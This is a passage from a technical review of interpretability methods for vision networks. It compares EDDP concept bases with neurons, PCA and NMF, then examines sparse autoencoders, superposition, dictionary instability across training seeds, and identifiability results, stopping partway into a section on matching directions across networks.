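Without standardisation, the margin target transfers less well between networks because its difficulty depends on the scale of their activations. Doubling all of a network's activations would double every projection and make the same target easier to meet without changing the concepts.

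### Tests of the encoding directions

Doumanoglou and colleagues first tested EDDP on artificial data that follow their model exactly, with three concepts and two distractors in eight dimensions. The detectors matched the three concepts perfectly (an IoU of 1.0), and the estimated encoding directions lined up with the true ones. Without the overlap loss, the detectors still found the concepts, but the typical error in the estimated amounts rose from 0.06 to 0.31. PCA could not have found these encoding directions because they weren't perpendicular, and NMF could not have found them because they had negative entries.

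The true encoding directions of real networks are unknown, so the researchers compared their estimates with the effect of changing the image. They altered images step by step to increase a detector's response and fitted a line to the path of the patch embeddings. On ResNet18 and EfficientNet, this line was within about 45 degrees of the estimated encoding direction (a cosine above 0.7) for around 90% of the pairs. Random directions in spaces this large would almost never be that close. The overlap loss made little difference, but estimates from all patches, instead of only those on which the detector fires, deviated clearly from the line. The test used only detectors with an IoU above 0.04, so the share may be lower for other detectors.

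The clearest evidence that encoding a concept needs a different direction from decoding it comes from a tiny network for recognising chess pieces. Doumanoglou and colleagues stamped the word "rook" on half of the rook images used for training. When they stamped every test image, the network classified all of them as rooks, and its accuracy was 34%. EDDP found a detector for the stamp. Subtracting the stamp along its encoding direction raised accuracy on the stamped images to 65%, while accuracy on unstamped images fell only from 93% to 92%. Subtracting along the decoding direction brought no improvement, and neither did nine out of ten random directions. However, the researchers already knew about the stamp, and they report the result for six directions, a number at which EDDP detected it.

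### Five networks against their neurons

For the main comparison, Doumanoglou and colleagues learned bases with three quarters as many directions as the last convolutional layer has channels, seven eighths as many, and the same number. The table shows results for the full-size bases, with the neurons' value first, then EDDP-U's, then the ratio between them. The last column counts the distinct labels among detectors with an IoU above 0.04.

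| Network | S1 | S2 | Mean average precision | Distinct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 34.61 → 52.51 (1.5) | 18.74 → 37.78 (2.0) | 0.43 → 0.51 (1.2) | 204 → 264 |
| EfficientNet | 35.94 → 40.38 (1.1) | 7.09 → 19.12 (2.7) | 0.29 → 0.36 (1.2) | 70 → 137 |
| Inception-v3 | 84.62 → 170.81 (2.0) | 14.27 → 32.13 (2.3) | 0.31 → 0.54 (1.7) | 138 → 256 |
| VGG16 | 30.61 → 41.20 (1.3) | 10.28 → 11.11 (1.1) | 0.29 → 0.31 (1.1) | 90 → 86 |
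| ResNet50 | 90.35 → 209.20 (2.3) | 16.63 → 33.04 (2.0) | 0.26 → 0.43 (1.7) | 205 → 265 |

EDDP-U beats the neurons on both scores in every network, and on four of the five it roughly doubles S2 or better. This is the best evidence so far that the method transfers, because duplicates can't raise S2 and the four networks differ in design, width and training data. Average precision, which needs no threshold, also rises in every network, but by less than S2, so part of the lead in S2 probably comes from learned thresholds. On Inception-v3 and ResNet50, however, the directions themselves rank patches much better than the neurons do.

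The paper reports no repeated runs. The ± values in its tables measure how much detectors within one basis differ, not how much results vary between training runs. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* that researchers should routinely report how consistent sparse autoencoder features are between runs, and the same argument applies to EDDP. The doubling of S2 on four networks is unlikely to be noise, but the 8% rise on VGG16 could be.

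The researchers also compared EDDP with PCA and NMF. NMF with as many components as channels returns the neurons, so the next table uses seven eighths as many components as channels.

| Network | S2: PCA | S2: NMF | S2: EDDP-U | Average precision: PCA | Average precision: NMF | Average precision: EDDP-U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5.62 | 18.16 | 32.07 | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| EfficientNet | 2.70 | – | 16.54 | 0.19 | – | 0.39 |
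| Inception-v3 | 4.10 | 15.86 | 25.77 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| VGG16 | 3.12 | 9.86 | 10.29 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| ResNet50 | 3.58 | 19.00 | 34.17 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

PCA comes last by a wide margin on every network, even on average precision, so thresholds alone don't explain its poor results. NMF scores close to the neurons, as one would expect with so many directions. It was also at a disadvantage because EDDP used the full grid of each image. To save computing time, Doumanoglou and colleagues averaged the grid down to 2 × 2 before fitting NMF, so each embedding used in the fit covered a quarter of the image and often mixed several concepts.

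### VGG16 and the reuse of settings

On VGG16, three successive versions of the method improved little on the neurons. The S2 scores for UIBE and CBE were nearly the same as the neurons' score, and EDDP-U's was only 8% higher. EDDP-U also detected slightly fewer distinct concepts than the neurons did.

On VGG16, 267 of the 377 EDDP-U detectors with an IoU above 0.04 are labeled as parts, but they share only 14 part labels. The neurons also cover 14 part labels, but with only 48 detectors. Compared with the neurons, EDDP-U has fewer scene labels (10 against 17) and more object labels (40 against 34). The part detectors may each respond to something more specific than Broden's labels, in which case S2 understates the gain. The crops they select fit this explanation, since they are more alike than the neurons' crops, with an average CLIP distance of 6.95 against 7.50. But average precision hardly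 changed, so the detectors are no better at finding what Broden does label.

Unsuitable settings could also be the cause. EDDP uses the two loss weights that the 2024 search favoured for ResNet18, although that search favoured quite different values for VGG16. Training with free directions was also shortest on VGG16. No experiment varied these settings on VGG16.

Results on EfficientNet can depend heavily on a single setting, the target for the margin loss. Doumanoglou and colleagues varied this target with 1,120 directions, where a lower target requires a wider margin.

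| Target | ResNet18: S1 | ResNet18: S2 | EfficientNet: S1 | EfficientNet: S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45.92 | 32.29 | 37.45 | 23.00 |
| 5 | 47.50 | 32.07 | 31.36 | 16.54 |
| 6 | 48.84 | 32.44 | 30.46 | 16.09 |

On ResNet18, which had 448 directions in this test, S2 barely changed. On EfficientNet, lowering the target from 5 to 4 raised S2 by 39%. The main results use 5 for both networks, so they understate EDDP's performance on EfficientNet. This is also a limit of reusing settings, because a user without labels could not have computed S2 to find that 4 was better. Even with a target of 5, the basis was well ahead of the neurons.

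On EfficientNet, PCA again beat EDDP-U only on S1, at all three sizes. Much of PCA's S1 score probably comes from small chance overlaps, as noted earlier, and at full size its average precision was half of EDDP-U's.

On Inception-v3, the results depend unevenly on the number of directions.

| Directions | S1 | S2 | Distinct labels above 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | 156.46 | 28.03 | 208 |
| 1,792 | 210.44 | 25.77 | 180 |
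| 2,048 | 170.81 | 32.13 | 256 |

The middle basis has the highest S1 but the fewest concepts. It has 992 object detectors for 65 object labels, or about 15 per label. It is also the only one of the three that the researchers trained with a first-stage learning rate of 0.01, ten times the usual value, and they give no reason. The dip in S2 may therefore come from the learning rate rather than the number of directions. On ResNet18, VGG16 and EfficientNet, S2 rose steadily with the number of directions, while on ResNet50 it stayed between 33 and 34.

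EDDP-C usually scores close to EDDP-U on S2, but its S1 on the full-size Inception-v3 basis is only 92.67. The low score comes from the overlap loss, not from the restriction to encoding directions. When Doumanoglou and colleagues kept the restriction but removed the overlap loss, S1 was 165.65, and when they added the overlap loss to EDDP-U, S1 fell to 92.53. This fits the algebra above, in which the two variants move patches identically at full size.

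### What free directions added

Ablations on three networks separate the effect of dropping perpendicularity from that of the new losses. The table gives the results for ResNet18 with 448 directions and EfficientNet with 1,120.

| Version | ResNet18: S1 | ResNet18: S2 | ResNet18: average precision | EfficientNet: S1 | EfficientNet: S2 | EfficientNet: average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
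| Perpendicular | 54.28 | 26.40 | 0.47 | 46.90 | 14.42 | 0.34 |
| Perpendicular, with uncertainty alignment | 54.56 | 26.06 | 0.48 | 52.94 | 16.38 | 0.36 |
| Free | 40.92 | 19.10 | 0.54 | 19.54 | 13.29 | 0.39 |
| Free, with focal sparsity | 39.26 | 25.36 | 0.53 | 25.42 | 14.10 | 0.40 |
| Also with the limit on detector size | 47.14 | 29.00 | 0.52 | 28.72 | 16.02 | 0.38 |
| Also with uncertainty alignment (EDDP-U) | 47.50 | 32.07 | 0.53 | 31.36 | 16.54 | 0.39 |

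Removing the constraint on the directions' angles immediately improved average precision, so detectors at other angles rank patches better. But the basis covered fewer concepts until the new losses spread the detectors out again.

The fairest comparison is between the two versions with uncertainty alignment. On ResNet18, free directions raise S2 by 23%, from 26.06 to 32.07. They raise it by 4% on ResNet50, from 33.00 to 34.17, and by 1% on EfficientNet. The evidence that free directions find more concepts therefore comes mainly from ResNet18. Average precision improves more consistently, by 0.03 to 0.05 on all three networks.

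A comparison with the earlier methods at full size points the same way.

| Method | ResNet18: S1 | ResNet18: S2 | ResNet50: S1 | ResNet50: S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UIBE | 60.93 | 28.39 | 124.73 | 18.47 |
| CBE | 69.43 | 31.53 | 131.73 | 26.94 |
| CBE with uncertainty alignment | 67.30 | 32.16 | 158.76 | 33.02 |
| EDDP-U | 52.51 | 37.78 | 209.20 | 33.04 |
| EDDP-C | 50.29 | 36.99 | 126.46 | 35.98 |

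EDDP-U scores higher than CBE on S2 for different reasons in different networks. On ResNet50, the whole gain comes from replacing CBE's classifier loss with uncertainty alignment. On ResNet18, most of the gain comes with the other changes, and S1 drops by 24%, so EDDP is not better than its predecessors on every measure.

### EDDP against labelled directions

On ResNet18, Doumanoglou and colleagues also compared a full-size EDDP-C basis with directions that IBD learned from labels. They trained IBD on the concepts already matched to EDDP's detectors, so the choice of concepts favoured EDDP.

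| Basis | Precision | Recall | F1 | Average precision | S2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBD | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 54.71 |
| EDDP-C | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 36.99 |
| EDDP-C with thresholds set from labels | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.47 | – |

When an EDDP detector fires, it is right almost as often as a detector from IBD, which is supervised. But EDDP detectors miss 80% of the patches that contain their concept, compared with 40% for IBD. Doumanoglou and colleagues suspect that the sparsity loss causes the extra misses, because it pushes detectors to fire rarely. On average, about three detectors fire on each patch with IBD, compared with 1.3 with EDDP.

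The last row tests that explanation by keeping EDDP's directions and choosing the thresholds that give the best F1. This closes about half of the gap in F1. The other half must come from the directions, and so must the difference in average precision, which does not depend on the threshold. Someone with labels for the concepts of interest should therefore still use them. EDDP's advantage is that it can find concepts nobody has labelled, and its high precision makes the detectors for those concepts easier to trust when they fire.

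### Readable directions and influential ones

A direction that is easy to name may still have little effect on the network's predictions. To measure this effect, the researchers shifted an image's embeddings at every position along an encoding direction and recorded whether the probability of a class rose or fell. The score for a concept and a class is 1 if the probability rises in every image, −1 if it falls in every image, and 0 if rises and falls balance. The table gives the average absolute value of this score for full-size bases.

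| Network | Neurons | PCA | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| EfficientNet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| VGG16 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| ResNet50 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Doumanoglou and colleagues conclude that more interpretable directions tend to have less influence. They suggest that a direction for one concept affects only the few classes that depend on it, while one that mixes many things affects many classes. The pattern is clear only on ResNet18. The differences are 0.01 on EfficientNet and Inception-v3, and the order is reversed on VGG16.

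The score is also a crude measure of influence because it doesn't account for how much a probability changes. In the two ResNets, a push along a given direction adds the same amount to a class's logit in every image. Classes that gain clearly more than the others therefore become more probable in nearly every image, even if the push is unrelated to anything in the network's usual inputs. As a result, almost any direction is likely to get a high score.

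A stricter test counts the encoding directions that affect at least one class significantly more than random ones do.

| Basis | EDDP-U | EDDP-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 448 directions | 264 | 304 |
| EfficientNet, 1,120 directions | 107 | 673 |
| ResNet50, 1,792 directions | 393 | 1,353 |

The choice of variant affects this count far more than it affects interpretability. On EfficientNet, fewer than a tenth of EDDP-U's directions are significant, compared with 60% of EDDP-C's, even though S2 is almost the same for both. Adding only the overlap loss to EDDP-U had a similar effect, giving 668 significant directions on EfficientNet and 1,676 on ResNet50. EDDP-C is the better choice for intervening on a network, though it lowers S1 by 30% on ResNet50.

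Doumanoglou and colleagues report another sign of a trade-off between interpretability and influence. On ResNet18, they compared EDDP's encoding directions with supervised directions for the same labels. They computed each supervised direction by subtracting the average embedding without the concept from the average with it. The supervised direction had more influence than every EDDP direction with its label in 34% of cases, which they interpret as favoring EDDP. But EDDP has nearly two directions per label. If supervised and EDDP directions were equally influential, a supervised direction would rank above two EDDP directions only a third of the time, which is close to the reported result.

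### Architecture and training data vary together

The five networks differ in training data as well as architecture, so the three trained on ImageNet allow a cleaner comparison. Their S2 ratios are 2.7, 2.3 and, for VGG16, 1.1, so ImageNet training alone can't explain why VGG16 gains so little. VGG16 also has the fewest channels of the three (512, against 1,280 and 2,048), and its settings were different. ResNet18 has 512 channels too, and its S2 doubled, but it was trained on scenes, for which Broden has many labels. Scenes make up 161 of the 264 distinct concepts that EDDP-U detects in ResNet18.

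Separating these causes would require running EDDP on the same architecture trained on different datasets, as Bau and colleagues did when they scored neurons. A VGG16 trained on Places365 would be most informative. If EDDP doubled that network's S2, the ImageNet version's poor result would have to do with what it learned from ImageNet or with which concepts Broden labels. If it didn't, the design of VGG16 or the choice of settings would be the likelier cause.

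All five tests also used the last convolutional layer, and none used a vision transformer. No basis had more directions than channels, although EDDP now allows this. Doumanoglou and colleagues left to future work a comparison with sparse autoencoders, which usually learn many more directions than there are channels.

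## Sparse autoencoders with more directions than dimensions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has several times as many directions as the layer has channels, unlike the EDDP bases tested so far. This design relies on the possibility that a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

### How concepts can outnumber channels

Superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) explored in small artificial networks, requires concepts to be sparse, meaning that each is absent from most patches. The smallest example has three concepts in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for fur, (−0.5, 0.87) for grass and (−0.5, −0.87) for brick. Each concept in a patch adds one unit along its direction.

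| Patch contains | Embedding | Projection: fur | Projection: grass | Projection: brick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fur and grass | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.25, detectors along the three directions get the first two patches right. The third patch looks empty because the contributions cancel. A rotation can't give each concept its own axis, since there are only two axes.

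Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe the interference this arrangement causes. A concept *i* present in amount *a*ᵢ adds *a*ᵢ(**f**ᵢ · **f**ⱼ) to the reading for concept *j*, where **f**ᵢ and **f**ⱼ are the two concepts' directions. A network can use a threshold to suppress this interference as long as the interference stays small.

A rough calculation shows how interference limits the number of concepts that can be present at once. Among 4,096 random unit directions in a layer with 512 channels, two directions typically have a dot product of about ±0.044. If 10 concepts are present in a patch, each with strength 1, the interference on an absent concept is typically about 0.14. A detection threshold of 0.5 then gives fewer than one false alarm among all the absent concepts. With 100 concepts present, the interference rises to 0.44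 and the same threshold gives about 500 false alarms.

It is harder to establish whether real layers work this way. Gorton and Lewis point out that nobody can measure superposition directly in a real network, because that would require knowing the network's true features. An SAE doesn't settle the question either, because its designer chooses how many directions it returns.

### Encoder, decoder and sparsity

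An SAE is a small network with one hidden layer. Its *encoder* turns a patch embedding **x** into a long list of amounts **z**, and its *decoder* rebuilds the embedding from them:

**z** = ReLU(**E**(**x** − **c**) + **e**)

**x̂** = **Vz** + **c**

The columns of **V** are the learned directions, known together as the dictionary. A dictionary eight times as large as a 512-channel layer has 4,096 of them. The vectors **c** and **e** are learned offsets. Training minimises

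‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λΣᵢ *z*ᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large amounts, which drives most of them to zero. The penalty also shrinks the amounts that remain. If a patch contains exactly 3 units of one direction, the loss (3 − *z*)² + λ*z* is lowest at *z* = 3 − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the amount even when it has the right direction. Training could also lower the penalty without making more of the amounts zero, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the amounts to match. To prevent this, designers fix the length of each direction at one or multiply each amount in the penalty by the length of its direction.

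A *top-k* SAE keeps the *k* largest entries of **z** and sets the others to zero. It has no penalty, so it avoids the shrinkage, but it uses the same number of active directions for every patch, whether the patch shows a blank wall or a crowded street.

SAEs and EDDP use "encoding" and "decoding" in opposite senses. An SAE's decoder contains the directions for writing a concept into an embedding, which EDDP calls encoding directions. The rows of the SAE's encoder read a concept and correspond to EDDP's decoding directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues note that an SAE learns its writing directions by reconstruction, whereas EDDP estimates them from the detectors' readings.

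### Reconstruction compared with UIBE's objective

UIBE doesn't train on reconstruction, because any full rotation reconstructs the input exactly, so it needs additional losses to keep its detectors from becoming inactive. In an SAE, the reconstruction loss discourages this because an all-zero **z** can't reconstruct the input. Individual entries can still stop responding to any input, and many training recipes include a remedy for these "dead" entries.

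An SAE is trained to reconstruct the embeddings, so its directions have to capture whatever makes the embeddings vary, whether or not people have a name for it, but they can miss a rare concept that adds little to the total error. An SAE also allows far more directions to be active at once, often dozens per patch, while UIBE's sparsity loss is lowest with one.

Both methods tend to merge concepts. Suppose "car" and "red" are perpendicular directions and a patch contains one unit of each. Representing them with two separate entries incurs a penalty of 2λ, while a single "red car" direction needs an amount of √2 and incurs 1.41λ. A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a specific direction such as "tennis racket" takes over part of the general concept "tennis", and the general direction stops firing on rackets. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien,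 Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) found that absorption systematically damaged the concept hierarchies in SAEs trained on visual data.

### Curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied SAEs to five early layers of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). The dictionaries had two to eight times as many directions as their layers or branches had dimensions. Gorton trained each SAE on 5 billion activations from ImageNet images, sampling ten positions per image and favoring those with strong activations.

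Earlier researchers had found neurons in this network that respond to curves at particular orientations, but the neurons left gaps between some of those orientations. Gorton tested both the neurons and the SAE directions on artificial curves with many orientations and radii. Some directions closely matched the known neurons, and others filled several of the gaps.

Another neuron responded to curves at two very different orientations. The SAE split it mainly into three directions, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. The maximum response of the double-curve direction fell, while the maximum responses of the two single-curve directions rose. This supports the idea that the neuron mixes two features, but it also means that what counts as one feature depends partly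 on the penalty's strength, λ.

Gorton inspected images from ten levels of activation for each direction, rather than relying on top-scoring images as is usual. But Gorton presents selected examples and describes the study as a very early report. It doesn't score whole dictionaries or compare SAEs with PCA, NMF or a learned rotation.

Gorton initially fitted SAEs to a single branch (the group of filters of one size) in two of the five layers. A later SAE, fitted to all branches of one of these layers, showed that many directions span several branches. Even the most concentrated direction had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with 5 × 5 filters. An SAE fitted to one branch therefore can't fully recover such directions.

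*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the work to five middle layers, using top-k SAEs with 32 active directions and dictionaries 16 times as large as the layers. In four of the five layers, directions concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch mostly responded to animals. They detected poses and positions in the earlier of these layers and particular species in the later ones. The evidence again consists of examples. Bozoukov trained only on the ten strongest positions in each image because most of the others show background, so these dictionaries may represent sky or walls poorly.

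### Residual and other convolutional networks

Gorton and Lewis trained an SAE on each of the four stages of ResNet18, with eight times as many directions as the stage has channels. The exact dictionary sizes are uncertain because the paper lists widths of 256 to 2,048 channels, which are those of ResNet50. On ordinary images, an average of 33 directions were active in the first stage and 126 in the last. By comparison, an average of 1.3 EDDP detectors were active per patch in the last layer of its ResNet18.

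Gorton and Lewis also compared an ordinary ResNet18 with versions trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered imperceptibly to cause a wrong answer. At the same number of active directions, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more resistant networks better. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition. But resistant networks might have less varied activations, which would also be easier to reconstruct.

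In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE activations are as useful for classification as the original embeddings by fitting linear ImageNet classifiers to each. The table gives the accuracy with the original embeddings, then with the SAE activations. CLIP and DINOv2 are vision transformers.

| Network | ImageNet photographs | Pencil sketches | Artistic renditions |
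|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 80.1% → 78.3% | 28.8% → 25.4% | 27.3% → 23.2% |
| CLIP | 79.7% → 81.9% | 53.5% → 53.8% | 57.5% → 55.8% |
| DINOv2 | 83.2% → 83.8% | 62.2% → 63.4% | 75.2% → 66.3% |

The SAE lowered accuracy on every dataset for the ResNet, but only on some for the transformers. Olson and colleagues suspect that the ResNet's features are too specific to ImageNet, its only training set. The test can't confirm this because the networks also differ in architecture. The test used one embedding per image rather than one per patch, so the SAE doesn't directly show where in an image a concept occurs. The same is true of *SALVE* (2025), which fitted an SAE to the pooled features of ResNet18.

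In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs directly with factorisation on a ResNet. They made collages of four objects from a known set and checked whether each kind of object had a direction that detected its presence. Accuracy was 0.82 for a top-k SAE and 0.83 for both PCA and a version of NMF that allows negative values in the directions. With 9 to 20 kinds of object in a set, always answering "absent" would already be right 56% to 80% of the time. The dictionaries also had exactly as many directions as there were kinds of object, so the test didn't use the SAE's main advantage.

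### Rediscovering withheld classes

Beattie and colleagues' ADE20K test, which used a vision transformer, is the main comparison of SAEs with older methods on concepts that people outlined in ordinary scenes. The SAE found more than three times as many classes as PCA. Its mean average precision was 0.224, compared with 0.093 for PCA, 0.088 for a version of NMF and 0.031 for k-means.

PCA had only 256 components, while the SAE had 16,384 candidate directions for each class. The number of candidates alone doesn't explain the result, because k-means had just as many and did worst. The SAE also didn't need many active directions, since a top-k version with 64 per patch predicted the classes slightly better than the original, which averaged 379. These results make SAEs a promising alternative for convolutional networks, but they don't show how an SAE would compare with UIBE or EDDP on Broden.

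### Different seeds, different dictionaries

An SAE starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can learn different directions. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred across seeds in a language-model SAE with 131,000 directions.

To measure this effect in vision models, Fel and colleagues paired the directions from one run one-to-one with those from another, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine. This average is the stability score. It is 1 for identical dictionaries and would be about 0.1 for unrelated dictionaries of the size tested. The table gives results for DINOv2, with 2,000 directions per dictionary. Both versions of NMF can handle negative activations.

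| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 55% | 0.93 |
| Semi-NMF | 67% | 0.93 |
| SAE with a sparsity penalty | 84% | 0.71 |
| Top-k SAE | 90% | 0.54 |

Fel and colleagues suggest that a score near 0.5 means that roughly half the concepts survive a change of seed and half are new, but the average would be the same if every direction had moved by 57 degrees.

The effect also depends heavily on the settings. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) measured a stability of 0.90 for top-k SAEs on DINOv2 with 3,072 directions, 32 of them active at a time, and 0.50 with 12,288 directions. The dictionaries of Fel and colleagues were smaller but had about 200 active directions, which may be why their score was so low.

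Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each SAE feature is to reappear in another training run. The stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, and each unstable feature had little effect on its own. In an artificial model, separate runs recovered the same low-dimensional subspace but divided it into different directions. This fits the earlier argument that some concepts occupy a plane rather than a line. Any two independent directions in a plane span it, so runs with different seeds may find different pairs.

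### Anchoring directions to the data

Fel and colleagues' remedy, the *archetypal* SAE, builds each direction from real activations. It condenses the data into 32,000 cluster centres with k-means, then requires each direction to be a weighted average of these centres, with non-negative weights. A relaxed version lets each direction deviate slightly from this average, up to a limit δ. On DINOv2, this version reached a stability of 0.93 and still explained 89% of the variance.

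Part of this stability may come from a shared starting point. In the published code, each direction starts at one of the cluster centres. If two runs use the same centres, they begin with the same dictionary, so their agreement is weaker evidence that independent searches reach the same answer. UIBE has a similar problem because it always starts from the neuron axes.

The archetypal SAE was also tested on convolutional networks, and in the collage test it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 0.82 to 0.96. Another test compared the learned directions with the class weights in each network's final layer. It took the cosine between each class's weights and the closest direction, then averaged over all classes.

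| Network | Directions | Top-k SAE | Archetypal, δ = 0 | Archetypal, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2,000 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ResNet50 | 32,000 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt | 2,000 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| ConvNeXt | 32,000 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.56 |

The archetypal SAE comes closer to the class weights on both networks, so this advantage carries over from one convolutional design to another. The best setting of δ doesn't carry over, since δ hardly matters on ResNet50, but on ConvNeXt the better value depends on the size of the dictionary. Directions that simply represent a whole class also score well, which was the concern about CBE's action detectors.

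### A return to sparse coding

Choi and colleagues blame much of the instability on the encoder. In the example with fur, grass and brick, the correct amount of fur is 1 whether or not grass or brick is present. A weighted sum of the two channels that ignored both grass and brick would have to be perpendicular to both of their directions, which is impossible because those directions span the whole plane. A single pass through a linear encoder therefore gets some amounts wrong, and these errors affect how training adjusts the directions.

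Their method, ConSDL, removes the encoder. For every patch, it searches for the non-negative amounts **a** that minimise

½‖**x** − **Va** − **c**‖² + λΣᵢ *a*ᵢ

ConSDL uses *sparse coding*, an older technique that represents each patch as a weighted sum of a few directions from a dictionary. A penalty sets most of the weights to zero but also shrinks the others, so ConSDL recalculates the nonzero weights without the penalty. It then updates the dictionary and repeats the process. An additional loss keeps directions that are active on the same patch from becoming too similar.

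On artificial data with 12,288 random directions in 768 dimensions, all occurring equally often, ConSDL's directions matched the true ones with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. An SAE with a sparsity penalty scored 0.37 and a top-k SAE scored 0.18. The next table shows stability across seeds on real activations, with about 32 active directions.

| Network | Directions | Penalty SAE | Top-k SAE | ConSDL |
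|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 3,072 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| CLIP | 6,144 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CLIP | 12,288 | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| DINOv2 | 3,072 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| DINOv2 | 6,144 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| DINOv2 | 12,288 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

ConSDL helps most with large dictionaries, where SAEs are least stable, but its own stability also falls as the dictionary grows. It also takes longer to train. Choi and colleagues tested it only on transformers, so its effect on convolutional layers is unknown.

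Stability alone can be misleading. On CLIP, with 12,288 directions and over 100 active, ConSDL was more stable without the loss that penalizes similar directions (0.85, compared with 0.78 with the loss), but 5,564 of its directions were near-duplicates. PCA also returns the same directions every time it runs on the same data, but few of them match anything people can name.

### When concepts are recoverable at all

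The instability raises the more basic question of whether the activations contain enough information to determine the concepts. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem in which unknown concepts, drawn from an unknown distribution, produce the activations through an unknown process. The concepts are *identifiable* if any two explanations of the same activations must agree, apart from harmless differences such as the order of the concepts.

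By their main theorem, the concepts are identifiable if the only transformations of them that are compatible with two sets of assumptions are harmless ones. The first set is about the distribution of the concepts, and the second is about how concepts produce activations.

For dictionaries, this leads to a known condition on the *spark*, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. If a patch contains at most *s* concepts, the spark must be greater than 2*s*. If two different sets of amounts gave the same embedding, their difference would be a combination of at most 2*s* directions that adds up to zero, which a spark above 2*s* rules out. Squires and Ravikumar show that the dictionary itself is then also determined, up to the order and scale of its directions.

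In the example with fur, grass and brick, the spark is 3, so the guarantee holds only when each patch contains one concept. In a layer with 512 channels, the spark can be as high as 513, which would extend the guarantee to 256 concepts per patch. But if just three directions lie in one plane, the spark falls to 3. This could easily happen when a concept spans a plane and a large dictionary gives it several directions.

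The theorem also assumes that every combination of *s* concepts can occur. This assumption fails for images when concepts exclude each other, as "car" and "plane" do in UIBE's motivating example. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the concepts may still be recoverable when it fails. Ordinary SAEs lack the guarantee because they don't enforce a minimum spark, although a researcher can check a dictionary's spark after training.

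Squires and Ravikumar also cover the case where there are no more concepts than dimensions, which is closer to UIBE's setting. Concepts that combine linearly and vary independently are then identifiable if at most one has a Gaussian distribution. Rotating a round Gaussian cloud leaves it unchanged, so no set of axes fits such data better than a rotated one. But mutually exclusive concepts aren't independent, so this result doesn't justify UIBE either.

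All these results assume unlimited data and a perfect search. Real training can fail even when the data contain enough information to recover the directions. In the tests with artificial dictionaries, ConSDL recovered the directions almost exactly from activations on which the SAEs failed, so the failure came from how the SAEs learn.

### What a changing basis means for transfer

Instability affects the three senses of transfer differently. A method can transfer even if its directions change with the seed, as long as every run gives a similarly interpretable basis. Among AlexNet's neurons, the number of detectors stayed about the same after retraining from new starting weights. Showing this for an SAE would require scoring several runs on each network.

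It is harder to judge whether the settings transfer between networks, because dictionary size and sparsity affect both stability and interpretability. A dictionary size that gives reproducible directions on one network may not do so on another, but a user can at least check this without labels by training the autoencoder twice and comparing the directions.

Claims that the directions themselves transfer between networks are the most vulnerable to variation between training seeds. Suppose half the SAE directions from ResNet18 have a counterpart in ResNet50. If two SAEs trained on ResNet18 with different seeds also share only half their directions, the missing matches are not evidence that the networks represent different concepts. If the two ResNet18 runs share 95%, the same result would suggest a real difference. A comparison between networks therefore needs repeated runs on each network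 as a baseline. The papers on UIBE, CBE and EDDP report no such runs, so the same uncertainty applies to their directions.

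## Whether different networks contain the same directions

A direction from ResNet18 can't simply be copied to another network. Shuffling a layer's channels, and reordering the next layer's weights to match, leaves a network's outputs unchanged, so channel 7 of one network has no special relation to channel 7 of another, even if both have the same architecture. The layers may also differ in width, and one network's activations may be ten times as large as the other's.

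To compare directions across two networks, researchers either run both on the same images and pair the directions whose readings rise and fall together, or fit a map from one network's embeddings to the other's. *Model Merging* (2026) also describes a way to pair neurons using only the weights, but it requires both networks to have the same layout.

### Matching on five images

Suppose network A has a sky direction and a wheel direction, network B has three unlabelled channels, and both process the same five photographs.

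| Photograph | A: sky | A: wheel | B: channel 1 | B: channel 2 | B: channel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
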